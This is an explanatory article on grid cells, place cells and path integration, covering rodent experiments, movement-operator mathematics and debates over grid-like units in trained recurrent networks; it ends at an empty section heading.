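# Grid-cell and place-cell analogies in artificial networks: can path integration be found in learned representations, and what would it show?

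## What are grid cells, place cells and path integration?

Place cells and grid cells are neurons in the mammalian brain whose firing depends on where the animal is. A place cell is active around one position, while a grid cell is active at many positions that form a regular triangular lattice over the ground the animal covers. Neuroscientists associate grid cells in particular with path integration, which means estimating one's position by adding up one's own movements, without landmarks.

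Researchers have reported units whose activity resembles that of grid cells or place cells in artificial neural networks trained to navigate and, more loosely, in language models trained only on text. A network path-integrates only if its internal activity has a structure that movement can act on and the network uses that structure to produce its output. A unit can have a lattice-shaped activity map in a network that meets neither condition, so its resemblance to a brain cell does not show that the network path-integrates.

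### Cells that fire by position

O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported the first place cells in 1971, in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that also matters for memory. As a rat explores a box, a place cell fires very little until the rat enters one patch of floor, called the cell's firing field. Other place cells have fields elsewhere, and together the fields cover the box. In a different box, the fields form a new arrangement that seems largely unrelated to the old one, a change called remapping.

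More than thirty years later, Hafting and colleagues reported the discovery of grid cells in rats in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex* (2005). These cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus that provides much of its input. Each cell fires when the rat is at any vertex of an imaginary grid of equilateral triangles covering the floor. Neighbouring cells have grids with the same spacing and orientation, but the grids are offset from one another. The grids aligned with landmarks but persisted without them, so Hafting and colleagues suggested that the cells might be part of a map based on path integration.

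Later recordings showed that the spacing changes in steps across the region. Grid cells fall into modules, groups of cells that have the same lattice, shifted relative to one another. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), a review of theories of the grid code, reports a handful of modules per animal, with thousands of neurons in each. The shifts within a module are spread evenly over all possible values, so some of its cells are firing near their peak wherever the rat stands. Because a module's pattern repeats, distinguishing one vertex from the next takes several modules with different spacings, much as reading the time from a clock takes both the minute hand and the hour hand.

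Because the firing pattern repeats across space, the states of a grid-cell module form a closed surface. The repeating tile is a rhombus, and the module's activity is the same at corresponding points on opposite edges. Joining each pair of opposite edges gives a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, describe how an animal's walk through a room corresponds to a path around this torus, which researchers have reconstructed from the joint activity of a module's cells.

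Sargolini and colleagues found another cell type in a deeper layer of the same cortex. These conjunctive cells fire when the rat is at a vertex of the lattice and facing a particular direction. They are the natural candidates for updating the position estimate.

### Adding up movements

Suppose someone starts at a door with their eyes shut and takes four steps north, then three steps east. If they have kept a running total, they know that they are four steps north and three east of the door, and that the straight way back is five steps roughly south-west, along a line they have never walked. If they instead go back three steps west and four south, the total returns to zero. *Origin and role of path integration* describes this computation, path integration, as turning a sense of motion into a sense of location.

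Path integration accumulates errors because every misjudged step stays in the total. *Stellate Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex Are Required for Spatial Learning* reports that mice that had learned to judge distance from their own movement became much less accurate as they travelled farther. Animals therefore use landmarks to correct the estimate when they can.

Dorrell and Whittington explain why a brain might use lattices for path integration by comparing them with the alternatives. Place cells are easy to update, because the active cell and the step taken determine which cell should be active next, but the brain needs a separate cell for every position. Cells with several irregularly scattered fields can mark far more positions, since each position has its own combination of active cells. However, one active cell and the step taken no longer determine which cell should be active next,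 so the circuit needs the whole combination and a separately learned rule for each place. In a grid module, a step north from any of a cell's fields leads to a field of the same neighbouring cell, whose lattice is shifted one step north. The same update rule therefore works at every position, and several modules together can still distinguish many positions.

### How a network of neurons could do it

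The leading account of the mechanism is the continuous attractor network. An attractor is a state of activity that a network settles into and then holds. In a continuous attractor, the stable states form a continuous range, so the network can hold any value in that range. The simplest version is a ring of neurons with one bump of activity, whose position on the ring represents the direction the animal is facing. Theorists proposed such rings in the 1990s, and experimenters later confirmed one in the fruit fly.

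Burak and Fiete (2009), in *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells*, developed a two-dimensional version. In their model, each neuron in a sheet receives inhibition from a ring of neurons around it, while the whole sheet receives steady excitation. If the inhibition is strong enough, activity breaks up into separate bumps arranged in a triangular lattice. At this stage, the lattice is a pattern across the sheet of neurons, not across locations in the room. If the whole pattern shifts, it is just as stable in its new place, so it stays there, and its place on the sheet can serve as a memory of position.

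The animal's movement shifts the pattern through offset connections between neurons. Each neuron is assigned a direction. An "east" neuron gets extra input when the animal heads east, in proportion to the animal's speed, and its outgoing connections are centred a few neurons to its east, so it pushes the pattern that way. When the animal stands still, the pushes in all directions cancel. When it runs east, the east neurons push harder than the others and the pattern slides east, faster for a faster run. An electrode in one neuron would pick up a burst each time a bump in the pattern passed over it, and these bursts, plotted against the animal's position in the room, would form a triangular lattice.

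Burak and Fiete fed such a network the velocities from a real rat's path. With 128 by 128 neurons, opposite edges of the sheet joined together and no noise, the network accumulated an error of less than 15 centimetres over about 260 metres and 20 minutes, compared with a grid spacing of about 48 centimetres. They estimated that, with realistic randomness in the firing, integration could stay accurate for 10 to 100 metres, or 1 to 10 minutes. In one network with unjoined edges, the pattern looked regular at any instant, but it slowly rotated, and it got stuck whenever the rat moved slower than about 10 centimetres per second. Single neurons in that network showed no grid.

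In a network that receives only velocity, a sharp lattice in one neuron's activity map implies accurate path integration, because a drift of half a grid spacing would put the firing in the gaps and blur the map. A network that also received information about position, for example from vision, could show a sharp lattice without path integration.

In the brain, the labelled neurons appear to be the conjunctive cells. In the circuit Dorrell and Whittington describe, a pure grid cell excites conjunctive cells with the same lattice, and each conjunctive cell projects back to the pure grid cell whose lattice is shifted slightly in the conjunctive cell's preferred direction. Vollan and colleagues estimated the connections between the two layers from spike timing and found this shifted pattern, which is unusually direct support for a theory that predates the measurement. The main rival account derives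 grids from interference between oscillations inside single cells. It does not explain the conjunctive cells, and Burak and Fiete calculated that the oscillations slip out of step within about a second, too soon to be useful.

### What happens when grid cells fail

To test whether an animal relies on a mechanism that could work, experimenters have to interfere with the cells. Damage to the medial entorhinal cortex impairs path integration in rodents, but it affects many cell types at once. Gil, Ancau and colleagues (2017) used a more selective method in *Impaired path integration in mice with disrupted grid cell firing*. They removed NMDA receptors, through which neurons respond to the transmitter glutamate, from the region behind the hippocampus that contains the entorhinal cortex. This disrupted the grid cells' firing but not that of the other position-related cells there and in the hippocampus.

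DKFZ's *The direct route from A to C*, an account from the researchers' institute, describes the behavioural test. Mice first swam to a platform through a straight or L-shaped corridor. The experimenters then removed the corridor, and the mice had to find the platform again in a dark room, with noise masking any useful sound. Normal mice managed at once. Mice with disrupted grid cells strayed from the best route, and those with worse disruption strayed further. When the experimenters turned on the light and marked the platform with a small flag, all the mice did about equally well, which rules out poor swimming or motivation as the cause. The team recorded from the same mice it tested, so it could also match each animal's loss of receptors to its grid disorder and navigation deficit, according to DFG's *Assessing the contribution of grid cells to path integration and spatial learning* (2021),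 the final report on the grant.

This is good evidence, but the swims were only about a metre long. Losing the receptors may also have changed something in the circuit that nobody recorded, and the match across animals would look the same if that change had caused the deficit. *Disruption of the grid cell network in a mouse model* gives some further reason for caution. In this study of mice that model Alzheimer's disease, young animals were already modestly impaired at path integration while their grids still had a normal spatial pattern, although the impairment worsened once the grids degraded.

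Grid patterns can break down during path integration. Chen, Manson and colleagues (2016), in *Absence of Visual Input Results in the Disruption of Grid Cell Firing*, found that complete darkness disrupts the grid patterns of mice, even when their sense of direction largely survives. Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025), in *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, recorded 931 grid cells in 17 mice that had to leave a home base, find a lever whose position changed, press it and return for food, with many trials in the dark. The cells' activity maps showed clear grid patterns while the mice foraged at random, but these patterns disappeared during the homing task.

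The cells still tracked movement, however. Pairs that fired together during foraging still fired together in the dark (the correlation across 1,863 pairs was 0.89), so the module kept its internal order. On the way home, the pattern shifted to take the lever as its reference point, so averaging over trials with the lever in different places blurred the lattice. The direction the cells represented also drifted, and the drift predicted which way the mouse would head for home. Judging these cells only by their maps in the homing task would have missed both the order and its use. Clark and Nolan (2024), in *Task-anchored grid cell firing is selectively associated with successful path integration-dependent behaviour*, likewise found that a mouse's grid cells can switch between firing tied to the task environment and firing that only tracks distance travelled, and that success was associated with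 firing tied to the task environment.

### Structure in one place, content in another

A widely held view is that the medial entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are found, represents the structure of the space, the neighbouring lateral entorhinal cortex represents what the animal senses, and the hippocampus combines the two into memories of what was where. Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020) based the design of an artificial network on this division in *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*.

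Path integration is appealing because it relies on structure that can be reused in new places. In any open space, going south, east, north and west by equal distances leads back to the start. Someone who already knows this rule only needs to learn what is at each spot in a new town, and can work out shortcuts without having tried them. Whittington and colleagues point out that family trees also have reusable structure. Someone who knows Bob's family and hears that Emily is his daughter can immediately work out how she is related to every other member, because "daughter" means the same step anywhere in the tree. If the brain stores such steps in the same way as it stores steps north, then path integration could also apply outside physical space.

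### Signals in spaces that are not places

Constantinescu and colleagues (2016) looked for this in people, using a "space" of cartoon birds whose two dimensions were neck length and leg length. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* describes the task. Volunteers first learned which bird shapes went with which Christmas symbols. In the scanner, they watched a bird change shape for one second, imagined the change continuing in the same direction for four more seconds, and chose the symbol they would have reached. Brain activity showed a six-fold pattern, in regions similar to those that show one during navigation. Pezzulo and colleagues review later reports of six-fold signals in monkeys weighing the size of a reward against its probability, and in people comparing fictional characters by competence and popularity. The effect is not universal, since the vowel study found no hexagonal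 pattern in a space of speech sounds.

None of these human studies recorded grid cells. Doctors can only rarely record single neurons in people with electrodes, mostly in epilepsy patients, so researchers use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. They then test whether the signal rises and falls six times as the direction of movement goes through a full circle. It is not obvious why grid cells would produce this signal, since the shifted lattices of a module should average out. *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations* (Bin Khalid, Reifenstein and colleagues, 2024) simulated the proposed explanations. The best supported was that conjunctive cells prefer headings along the axes of their own lattice. Fatigue in cells that fire again too soon could also produce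 the signal, but there was too little cellular data to tell whether it does. The proposal that cells with similar shifts cluster in one block of tissue had no clear support. The size of the effect also depended heavily on the routes the simulated subjects took. A six-fold fMRI signal is therefore compatible with grid-cell activity but is only indirect evidence of it.

Aronov, Nevers and Tank (2017), in *Mapping of a non-spatial dimension by the hippocampal/entorhinal circuit*, recorded directly from cells in rats during a non-spatial task. The rats learned to hold down a joystick while a tone rose in pitch and to let go within a target range. The speed of the rise varied from trial to trial, so the rats could not rely on timing alone. About 40% of the cells recorded in the hippocampus and 51% of those in the medial entorhinal cortex changed their firing during the task, many of them in discrete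 fields like those of place cells. The cells that changed their firing included a quarter of the place cells and a third of the grid cells. Hardly any hippocampal cells responded when the same sounds were played to a rat that was not doing the task.

The experiment established that the same neurons serve both tasks, but it could not test for a lattice in an abstract space. Grid cells had at most a few fields along the pitch axis, too few for Aronov and colleagues to check whether they were slices through a lattice. Place cells and grid cells were also somewhat less likely than the cells around them to take part in the sound task. *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*, a review, notes that only 5.5% of the hippocampal cells and 9.4% of the entorhinal cells were tied to a particular frequency rather than to some other moment of the task. *Brain Bases for Navigating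 Acoustic Features* mentions that people implicitly associate high notes with high places, so pitch may be more closely related to space than it seems.

### A few terms from machine learning

Artificial networks are much easier to inspect than brains, because a researcher can read out and alter any unit. A recurrent network takes its input one step at a time and computes its new internal activity from that input and its own previous activity. The continuous attractor network is a recurrent network whose connections theorists set by hand. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes all the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a given text in parallel, through a stack of layers. An attention head is a component that, for each token, weighs the tokens up to that point and brings in information from the ones with the most weight. The residual stream is the vector that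 the transformer carries from layer to layer for each token, with each layer adding its results.

A probe is a small, separate model trained to predict some quantity, such as position, from a network's internal activity. A sparse feature is a direction in that activity that is active on few inputs. Researchers find sparse features with a method called dictionary learning. A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, so researchers also intervene on the activity. Ablation means removing a unit, a direction or a larger part of the activity to see what the network can no longer do. Activation patching means recording activity while the network processes one input and inserting it while the network processes another. If the inserted activity carries position, a network at step 12 that receives the activity from step 30 should continue as though it were at step 30.

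## What would count as path integration in a learned representation?

Call a network's latent representation, the vector of internal activity by which it encodes its situation, g(x) when the network is at position x. To path-integrate, the network needs a rule that takes this vector and a movement d and produces the vector for the new position:

g(x + d) = f(g(x), d)

This equation alone is easy to satisfy. If every position has its own vector, f can be a lookup table that lists the right successor for each vector and each movement. But such a table needs a separate entry for every position. It doesn't capture the fact that a step north is the same displacement everywhere, so someone who had filled in the entries for one half of a room could not use them to work out the other half.

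### One operator for each movement

Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, make the demand stricter. Each movement must have its own matrix, which gives the right new vector wherever the movement starts:

g(x + d) = W(d) g(x) for every x

The matrix W(d) is a movement operator. Multiplying the vector for any position by W(north) gives the vector for the position one step further north.

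Movement a followed by movement b ends in the same place as the single movement a + b, so W(b)W(a) has the same effect as W(a + b), and the order of the two movements does not matter. Standing still leaves the vector unchanged, and W(−d) undoes W(d). The movements in a closed loop add up to zero, so applying their operators in sequence returns the vector to its starting value.

*On Path Integration of Grid Cells* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2020) states the conditions on standing still and combining movements for updates of any form, including nonlinear ones. A trained network meets these conditions only approximately, so it matters how fast its errors grow. Gao, Xie and colleagues trained a linear model on single steps, then chained its updates for 500 steps in a square one metre wide. The estimated position was off by 1.9 centimetres on average. When they decoded the position after each step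 and replaced the vector with the stored code for that position, the error stayed below 0.01 centimetres.

The movement equation has a trivial solution in which the vector is the same at every position and the identity matrix works for every movement. Such a vector carries no information about position, so Dorrell and colleagues also require different positions to have different vectors, at least down to some useful resolution.

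Gao and colleagues use matrices for mathematical convenience, and a network could path-integrate without them. Standard recurrent networks have fixed weights and receive the movement as an extra input, so they don't store a separate matrix for each movement, such as W(north). A matrix fitted to such a network describes the overall effect of its update. Continuous attractor networks update their activity nonlinearly, although Gao and colleagues think that the hand-designed ones satisfy their general conditions. A poor linear fit is therefore weak evidence against path integration. But if the update rule f can be any function, every code that distinguishes positions would count as path-integrating. A reasonable compromise is to allow some nonlinearity but fit the rule at some positions and test it at others.

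### Why the operators are rotations

Two units could encode position along a corridor as the cosine and sine of an angle that grows by 30 degrees per metre. The angle is 0 at the door, 120 degrees four metres in, and 210 degrees three metres further on. The operator for a step of d metres rotates the vector of the two activities by 30d degrees, wherever the step starts. The angles of successive rotations add, and walking back reverses the rotation. After 12 metres the vector has turned 360 degrees and the code repeats.

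On a two-dimensional floor, the angle can change with movement along one chosen direction and stay fixed during movement at right angles to it. A unit like this has an activity map of parallel stripes and is called a band cell. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) includes a proof that, for a pair of such units, a chain of steps is equivalent to one rotation whose angle depends only on the net displacement. Pairs with stripes in other directions supply the rest of the position.

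Gao and colleagues explain why rotations are the natural solution by dividing a movement into many tiny ones. A fixed matrix B determines the small change that each one makes to the vector, and compounding these changes gives the matrix exponential exp(Bd). If B is skew-symmetric (equal to minus its own transpose), exp(Bd) is a rotation. Rotation preserves the vector's length, so the total activity, measured as a sum of squares, is the same at every position.

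Dorrell and colleagues reach a more general result through representation theory, the study of sets of matrices that combine in the same way as, say, movements. They treat the floor as a small patch of a very large torus, because the theorem they need applies to closed surfaces. On a torus, any consistent set of movement matrices splits into independent blocks once the units are suitably mixed. Each block either leaves its part of the vector unchanged or rotates two dimensions at its own frequency.

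This limits each unit's activity map to a constant plus a weighted sum of waves from a set that all the units share. Each wave takes up two dimensions of the vector, one for its sine and one for its cosine, and the constant takes up another. A population of 64 units can therefore use at most 31 waves. A sharp, isolated bump like a place cell's field requires many waves, so a small population cannot cover a large space with such fields.

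An artificial network could path-integrate without any periodic units by storing its distance east in one unit and its distance north in another. The vector (x, y, 1), which holds these coordinates, also satisfies the movement equation, with a matrix that adds the step to the first two entries. Dorrell and colleagues exclude this vector because firing rates cannot be negative or grow without limit. But many artificial units can take negative values, and the coordinates stay bounded in a room of limited size.

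Even in a periodic code, the units need not look like grid cells. Random mixtures of waves also satisfy the equation, though their maps look meaningless. More generally, mixing the units of a working code with any invertible matrix S gives another working code, with S W(d) S⁻¹ as the new operator. This mixing preserves the structure that movement acts on but may completely change the tuning of individual units.

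Dorrell and colleagues get grid cells by adding two requirements: firing rates must be non-negative and limited, and the positions an animal visits must have clearly different codes. A sum of waves dips below zero unless a constant is added, and that constant is wasted activity because it is the same everywhere. Adding waves at multiples of a base frequency raises the troughs, so less of the constant is needed, and the resulting map is a lattice of peaks. The population has few waves to share, so other units reuse the same ones with different shifts, and together these units form a module. Waves of intermediate length are the most useful, because very long ones barely vary within the area an animal visits and very short ones separate points that hardly need separating. A hexagonal arrangement fits the most waves into this intermediate range.

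In their simulations, removing any one of the three requirements stopped grid cells from appearing. Without the movement requirement, for instance, units had several randomly scattered bumps. The argument is partly heuristic, and they support it with simulations rather than a proof that grids are optimal.

The triangular shape of the lattice also depends on assumptions other than path integration. Moazzezi (2016), in *Grid-like structure is optimal for path integration*, looked for the activity maps most sensitive to small displacements under Gaussian noise. On a ring, the best map was a sine wave. In two dimensions it was a rectangular grid, but Moazzezi had assumed that each map is an east–west pattern multiplied by a north–south pattern. Peaks in such a product always fall in rows and columns, so the assumption ruled out a triangular lattice.

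### A code made of two rings

A periodic code can save units and still be easy to update. Suppose a loop has 15 positions, numbered 0 to 14. Activity in one ring of three units repeats every three positions, and activity in another ring of five units repeats every five. Exactly one unit in each ring is active at a time. The table gives the number of the active unit in each ring.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
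|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Ring of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Position 7 has the code (1, 2). To take a step of 4, the ring of five shifts by four places, from 2 to 1. The ring of three also shifts by four places, which is one full turn plus one place, so it goes from 1 to 2. The new code is (2, 1), which is position 11. Each ring shifts independently of the other, and the same two shifts work for a step of 4 from any position. If the units are spaced evenly around a circle, each shift is also a rotation, by 120 degrees per place in the ring of three and 72 degrees per place in the ring of five.

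Eight units can distinguish as many positions here as fifteen place units because 3 and 5 have no common factor. *Position Estimation Based on Grid Cells and Self-Growing Self-Organizing Map* explains the general rule, the Chinese remainder theorem, by which periods with no common factors identify every position up to their product. Rings of 3 and 6 would use nine units and distinguish only six positions. Adding a ring of 7 to those of 3 and 5 brings the total to 15 units and 105 positions. According to *Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation*, the resolution of a grid code grows exponentially with the number of neurons, while that of a code with one peak per neuron grows linearly.

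The drawback is that similar codes can belong to distant positions. If the ring of three slips by one place at position 7, the code changes from (1, 2) to (2, 2), which is the code for position 2. Spare capacity helps, and *What grid cells convey about rat location* (2008) suggests that grid cells could use their spare capacity for error correction. With rings of 3, 5 and 7 but only the first 15 positions in use, a slip in any one ring produces a code that matches none of them, so the error is at least detectable.

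A pure place code, with one unit for each of the 15 positions, also has a movement operator. A step of 4 shifts the active unit by four places, wherever it is. A random many-field code represents each position with an arbitrary combination of the same eight units. A matrix for the step of 4 would then have to satisfy 120 equations (eight for each of the 15 positions) with only 64 entries, so there is generally no solution.

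If the random code had 20 units, though, there would usually be such a matrix. With more units than positions, the position vectors are usually linearly independent, so some matrix will send each vector to its successor, even if the vectors have nothing to do with the layout of the space. Large networks have thousands of units, so a researcher could easily find a "movement operator" that is really a lookup table. Researchers can check for this by testing the matrix at positions not used to fit it. For the two rings, any matrix that gives the right result for a step of 4 from each of positions 0 to 6 is also right at the other eight positions, whereas for the random code with 20 units, the results at the first seven positions don't constrain the results at the rest.

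### Which code is best, and when

Grid modules may be a good way to path-integrate, but that alone doesn't show that a network with them path-integrates or that a network without them doesn't. Dorrell and Whittington provide a way to check both inferences. They computed the best code for position under several conditions, always with non-negative activity and, again, a fixed sum of squared activity at each position. They varied whether the code had to satisfy the movement equation, whether neurons were scarce or plentiful, and whether the measure of a good code was linear or nonlinear.

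Both measures reward a code for giving different positions different vectors. The linear measure keeps rewarding extra separation between vectors that are already far apart. The nonlinear measure stops once two vectors are far enough apart to distinguish, so further gains come from separating pairs that are still easy to confuse. This difference corresponds to how the rest of the system reads the code. In the two-ring example, a readout for position 7 that simply adds the activity of its two units gives 2 at position 7, but also 1 at positions 4 and 12, among others. Only a nonlinear step, such as a threshold, can turn this into a clean yes or no, so a system limited to linear readouts gains little from codes that rely on combinations.

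| | Linear measure | Nonlinear measure |
|---|---|---|
| Few neurons, no path integration | Place cells | Cells with several random fields |
| Few neurons, path integration | One grid module | Several grid modules |
| Many neurons, with or without path integration | Place cells | Place cells |

When neurons are scarce, grid modules are the best code only if the code has to support path integration. All the cells in a module share one lattice with the same axes, which is a poor design for a code that only has to identify positions, because positions one lattice period apart produce the same response in every cell. Rotating or rescaling some of the lattices would usually help distinguish them. Some objectives that do not involve movement also produce hexagonal maps, but Dorrell and Whittington report that the axes then differ from cell to cell. A hexagonal map in one unit is therefore much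 weaker evidence of path integration than a set of units whose maps have the same axes and spacing and differ only by a shift.

When a network has more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells are the best code regardless of the other demands on the code. The limit on the number of waves is then so high that it hardly constrains the code. Finding place-like units or failing to find grids in such a network is therefore almost no evidence about whether it path-integrates. This applies to many artificial networks, which have far more units than there are positions in the task they are tested on.

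These results describe ideal codes, which training may not find. They also assume non-negative activity, without which a network could use plain coordinates. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several modules emerge as the best code without being built in, and both use the nonlinear measure that Dorrell and colleagues proposed.

### How strong each kind of finding is

Evidence for path integration in a network varies widely in strength. From weakest to strongest, researchers might find that a probe can decode position, that single units are tuned to position, that the position vectors have a regular geometry, that one operator per movement works at all positions, or that intervening on the code changes the network's behaviour as the operator predicts. A network can pass a stronger test without passing the weaker ones. For example, after the mixing described above, the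 operators still work, although the units may no longer have recognisable fields.

Decoding position shows only that the information is present. A probe can read position well from a random many-field code, and it can even do the path integration itself. If a network stores each past step in a separate part of its activity, a linear probe that adds up those parts will recover the position, although the network never added them.

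Tuned units are somewhat better evidence, because they can be found without training a probe, and the network is less likely to be storing only a list of steps. But fields appear in codes with and without movement operators. They can also disappear from averaged maps while the cells keep tracking movement, as Peng and colleagues observed in homing mice.

Regular geometry is a property of the whole population. Position vectors might lie on a ring or a torus, or equal steps might change the vector by equal amounts. Gao and colleagues define a precise version of the second property, called isotropic scaling, in which small steps of equal length from the same position change the vector by the same distance, whatever their direction. This is useful because noise in the activity then causes equally large position errors in all directions. However, a network that sees landmarks could have the same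 regular geometry without ever computing a new position from the previous one.

An operator that works at positions left out of the fitting is much stronger evidence, especially if operators for different movements combine correctly and closed loops return to the start. This establishes that the representation has a structure that could be used to update position from movement, but not that the network uses it that way. A network that received its coordinates at every step and computed their sines and cosines afresh would produce vectors that satisfy the movement equation exactly, without integrating anything. The test network should therefore receive only its starting point and movements.

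Even then, the network might keep its real position estimate elsewhere, with the regular code as a by-product. Dorrell and Whittington describe trained recurrent networks that can still path-integrate without their grid-like units. Intervention can distinguish a by-product from the code that the network relies on. Suppose that a network with the two-ring code is at position 7, and a researcher changes only the ring of three, moving it from 1 to 2. The code now stands for position 2. After a step of 4, the network should behave as though it were at position 6 if it relies on this code, or at position 11 if it keeps its estimate elsewhere.

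Testing such a specific prediction is more informative than ablation alone. Removing units can impair a network for many reasons, including general disruption, but general disruption is unlikely to make it answer position 6 in particular, or to produce the predicted wrong answers for other starting points and steps.

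## Do networks trained to track position develop grid cells?

Recurrent networks learn to path-integrate fairly easily. Given a starting point and a stream of velocities, most learn to estimate their position to within 10 centimetres in a simulated room about two metres wide. Whether they also develop grid-like cells depends on other design choices, such as the format of the network's position output. Researchers have argued since 2018 about which choices matter and whether grids that depend on them have much to do with path integration.

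### The first grid-like units

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a network of 100 recurrently connected units to track a simulated animal in a walled arena. At each of 500 time steps, the network received the animal's speed and direction and had to output its x and y coordinates. The units' activity could be positive or negative, and each unit received random noise. Training penalised position errors, large input and output weights, and high activity, the last as a stand-in for the energy neurons use to fire.

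In a square arena, some units developed several firing fields on a lattice, usually a rectangular one. In triangular and hexagonal arenas, the lattice was closer to triangular. Real rats' grids are triangular even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei suggested that this might be because laboratory rats have been in places of other shapes, and that raising rats in a single square box could test the idea. The units' lattices also repeated only a few times across the arena. Some other units were active in stripes, usually parallel to a wall. Others were active along a wall or had stable but irregular maps.

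In the same year, Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal grids in a square arena, in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. Their network was part of an agent that learned to navigate from rewards, by reinforcement learning. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) reproduced the set-up and describe it in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*. The recurrent part was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose units have learned gates that control what they store and forget. It received movement signals and had to output the activity of simulated place cells, each with a field of only about one square centimetre. The grid-like units were in an extra layer between the LSTM and the output and had no recurrent connections with one another. During training, dropout at a rate of 0.5 switched off a random half or so of the units in this layer at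 a time. Banino and colleagues concluded that grid-like representations emerge in a generic network trained to path-integrate.

### How researchers score a grid

Researchers usually decide whether a unit counts as a grid cell by computing its grid score, a measure borrowed from animal recordings. They first average the unit's activity at each position to get its activity map. They then slide a copy of the map over the original and record how well the two match at each displacement. For a triangular lattice, the resulting picture, called an autocorrelogram, has a central peak surrounded by six others. The researchers cut out a region that contains the six outer peaks but not the central one, rotate it, and correlate it with the unrotated version. If ρ(θ) is the correlation after a rotation by θ degrees, the version of the score that Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of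 co-emergence of grid and place fields*, use is:

grid score = min(ρ(60), ρ(120)) − max(ρ(30), ρ(90), ρ(150))

A triangular lattice matches itself after turns of 60 and 120 degrees but not after turns of 30, 90 and 150 degrees, so it has a high grid score. A square lattice has a low grid score because it matches itself after a 90-degree turn. A similar score for square lattices measures the match at 90 degrees instead.

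Maps that are not grids can score highly. Blurring a map of random numbers (low-pass filtering) produces blobs of similar size and roughly similar spacing, and in some maps the blobs will happen to lie in a nearly six-fold arrangement. A network has hundreds or thousands of units, so a researcher who displays the best-scoring ones may be displaying such accidents. Some scoring procedures make accidental high scores more likely. In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, for example, each unit's score is the highest over a range of ring sizes. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) found that the units in Banino and colleagues' network scored no higher than blurred noise. Banino and colleagues' network also failed outside its training arena. When the simulated animal walked past where a wall had been,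 the units' activity usually froze at the value it had at the boundary.

The score also has no natural cut-off. Researchers have used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8, and lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 can multiply the number of "grid cells" in a single network by nine. A strict threshold may exclude a true lattice that bends near the walls but include a map with just three blobs in a triangle and no repetition. Because the score describes one unit at a time, it does not measure whether the units share the same axes and spacing. Shared axes and spacing are better evidence of a code suited to path integration.

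### Hexagons from the output code

In a 2019 study, Sorscher and colleagues trained three kinds of network. An LSTM like that of Banino and colleagues and a simple recurrent network received velocities and had to output place-cell activity. A one-layer network received place-cell activity instead of velocities, so it could not path-integrate.

With broad Gaussian place cells, whose activity falls off smoothly with distance from one position, all three networks developed square lattices. With centre-surround place cells, which are active around one position and suppressed in a ring around it, they developed irregular, blotchy patterns. When Sorscher and colleagues also required the hidden activity to be non-negative, all three developed hexagonal grids.

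Their explanation covers only the final step, in which the network computes the place-cell outputs as weighted sums of the hidden units' activity. Let P be a table of the target outputs with a row for each position in the room, G the same kind of table for the hidden units' activity, and W the matrix of output weights. Training has to reduce the error ‖P − GW‖². With a limited number of hidden units, the best G contains the patterns that account for most of the variation in P, as in principal component analysis. Because the simulated place cells cover the room evenly, these patterns are waves, which are parallel stripes with some spacing and direction. The hidden units will therefore learn whichever waves are strongest in the targets.

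A centre-surround target makes waves of intermediate length the strongest. It is often built as a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bump minus a broad one. A bump contains waves longer than itself almost at full strength, but hardly any much shorter ones, because their crests and troughs cancel within it. Take a narrow bump with a standard deviation of 12 centimetres and a broad one of 24 centimetres, each scaled to the same total volume. The strength of a wave of length λ in a bump of width σ is exp(−σ²k²/2), where k = 2π/λ, which gives these values:

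| Wavelength | Narrow bump | Broad bump | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 cm | 98% | 93% | 5% |
| 160 cm | 89% | 64% | 25% |
| 80 cm | 64% | 17% | 47% |
| 40 cm | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| 20 cm | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The narrow bump alone is a low-pass filter, which passes the longest waves most strongly. In the difference between the two bumps, the long waves nearly cancel, so the target is a band-pass filter that keeps wavelengths around 80 centimetres. The researcher sets this band by choosing the bumps' widths. The cancellation also depends on their relative heights. If the bumps were equally high, the broad one would have four times the narrow one's volume, and the longest waves would again be the strongest.

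The theory accounts for all three patterns. With a Gaussian target, the strongest waves are the longest that fit in the room. In a square room, these run parallel to the walls and combine into a square lattice. With a centre-surround target, waves of the favoured length are equally strong in every direction, so a unit can combine any of them into an irregular pattern. If activity cannot be negative, combinations with high peaks and shallow troughs do better because they lose less. When two waves that each range from −1 to 1 cross at right angles, their sum ranges from −2 to 2. When three such waves cross at 60 degrees and their crests coincide, the sum reaches 3 but never falls below −1.5. The constraint therefore favours the three-wave combination, whose peaks form a triangular lattice.

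In the 2023 study, Sorscher and colleagues separately examined the effects of non-negativity and weight decay, a penalty on large recurrent weights, in the simple recurrent network. Networks with non-negative units had higher average grid scores at every strength of weight decay. But networks could path-integrate accurately in the training arena with or without this constraint. Stronger weight decay helped them do so beyond the arena's walls, up to the point where training failed. So even in the results most favourable to grids, the constraint that produced hexagonal patterns did not explain how well the networks tracked position.

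### The "No Free Lunch" objection

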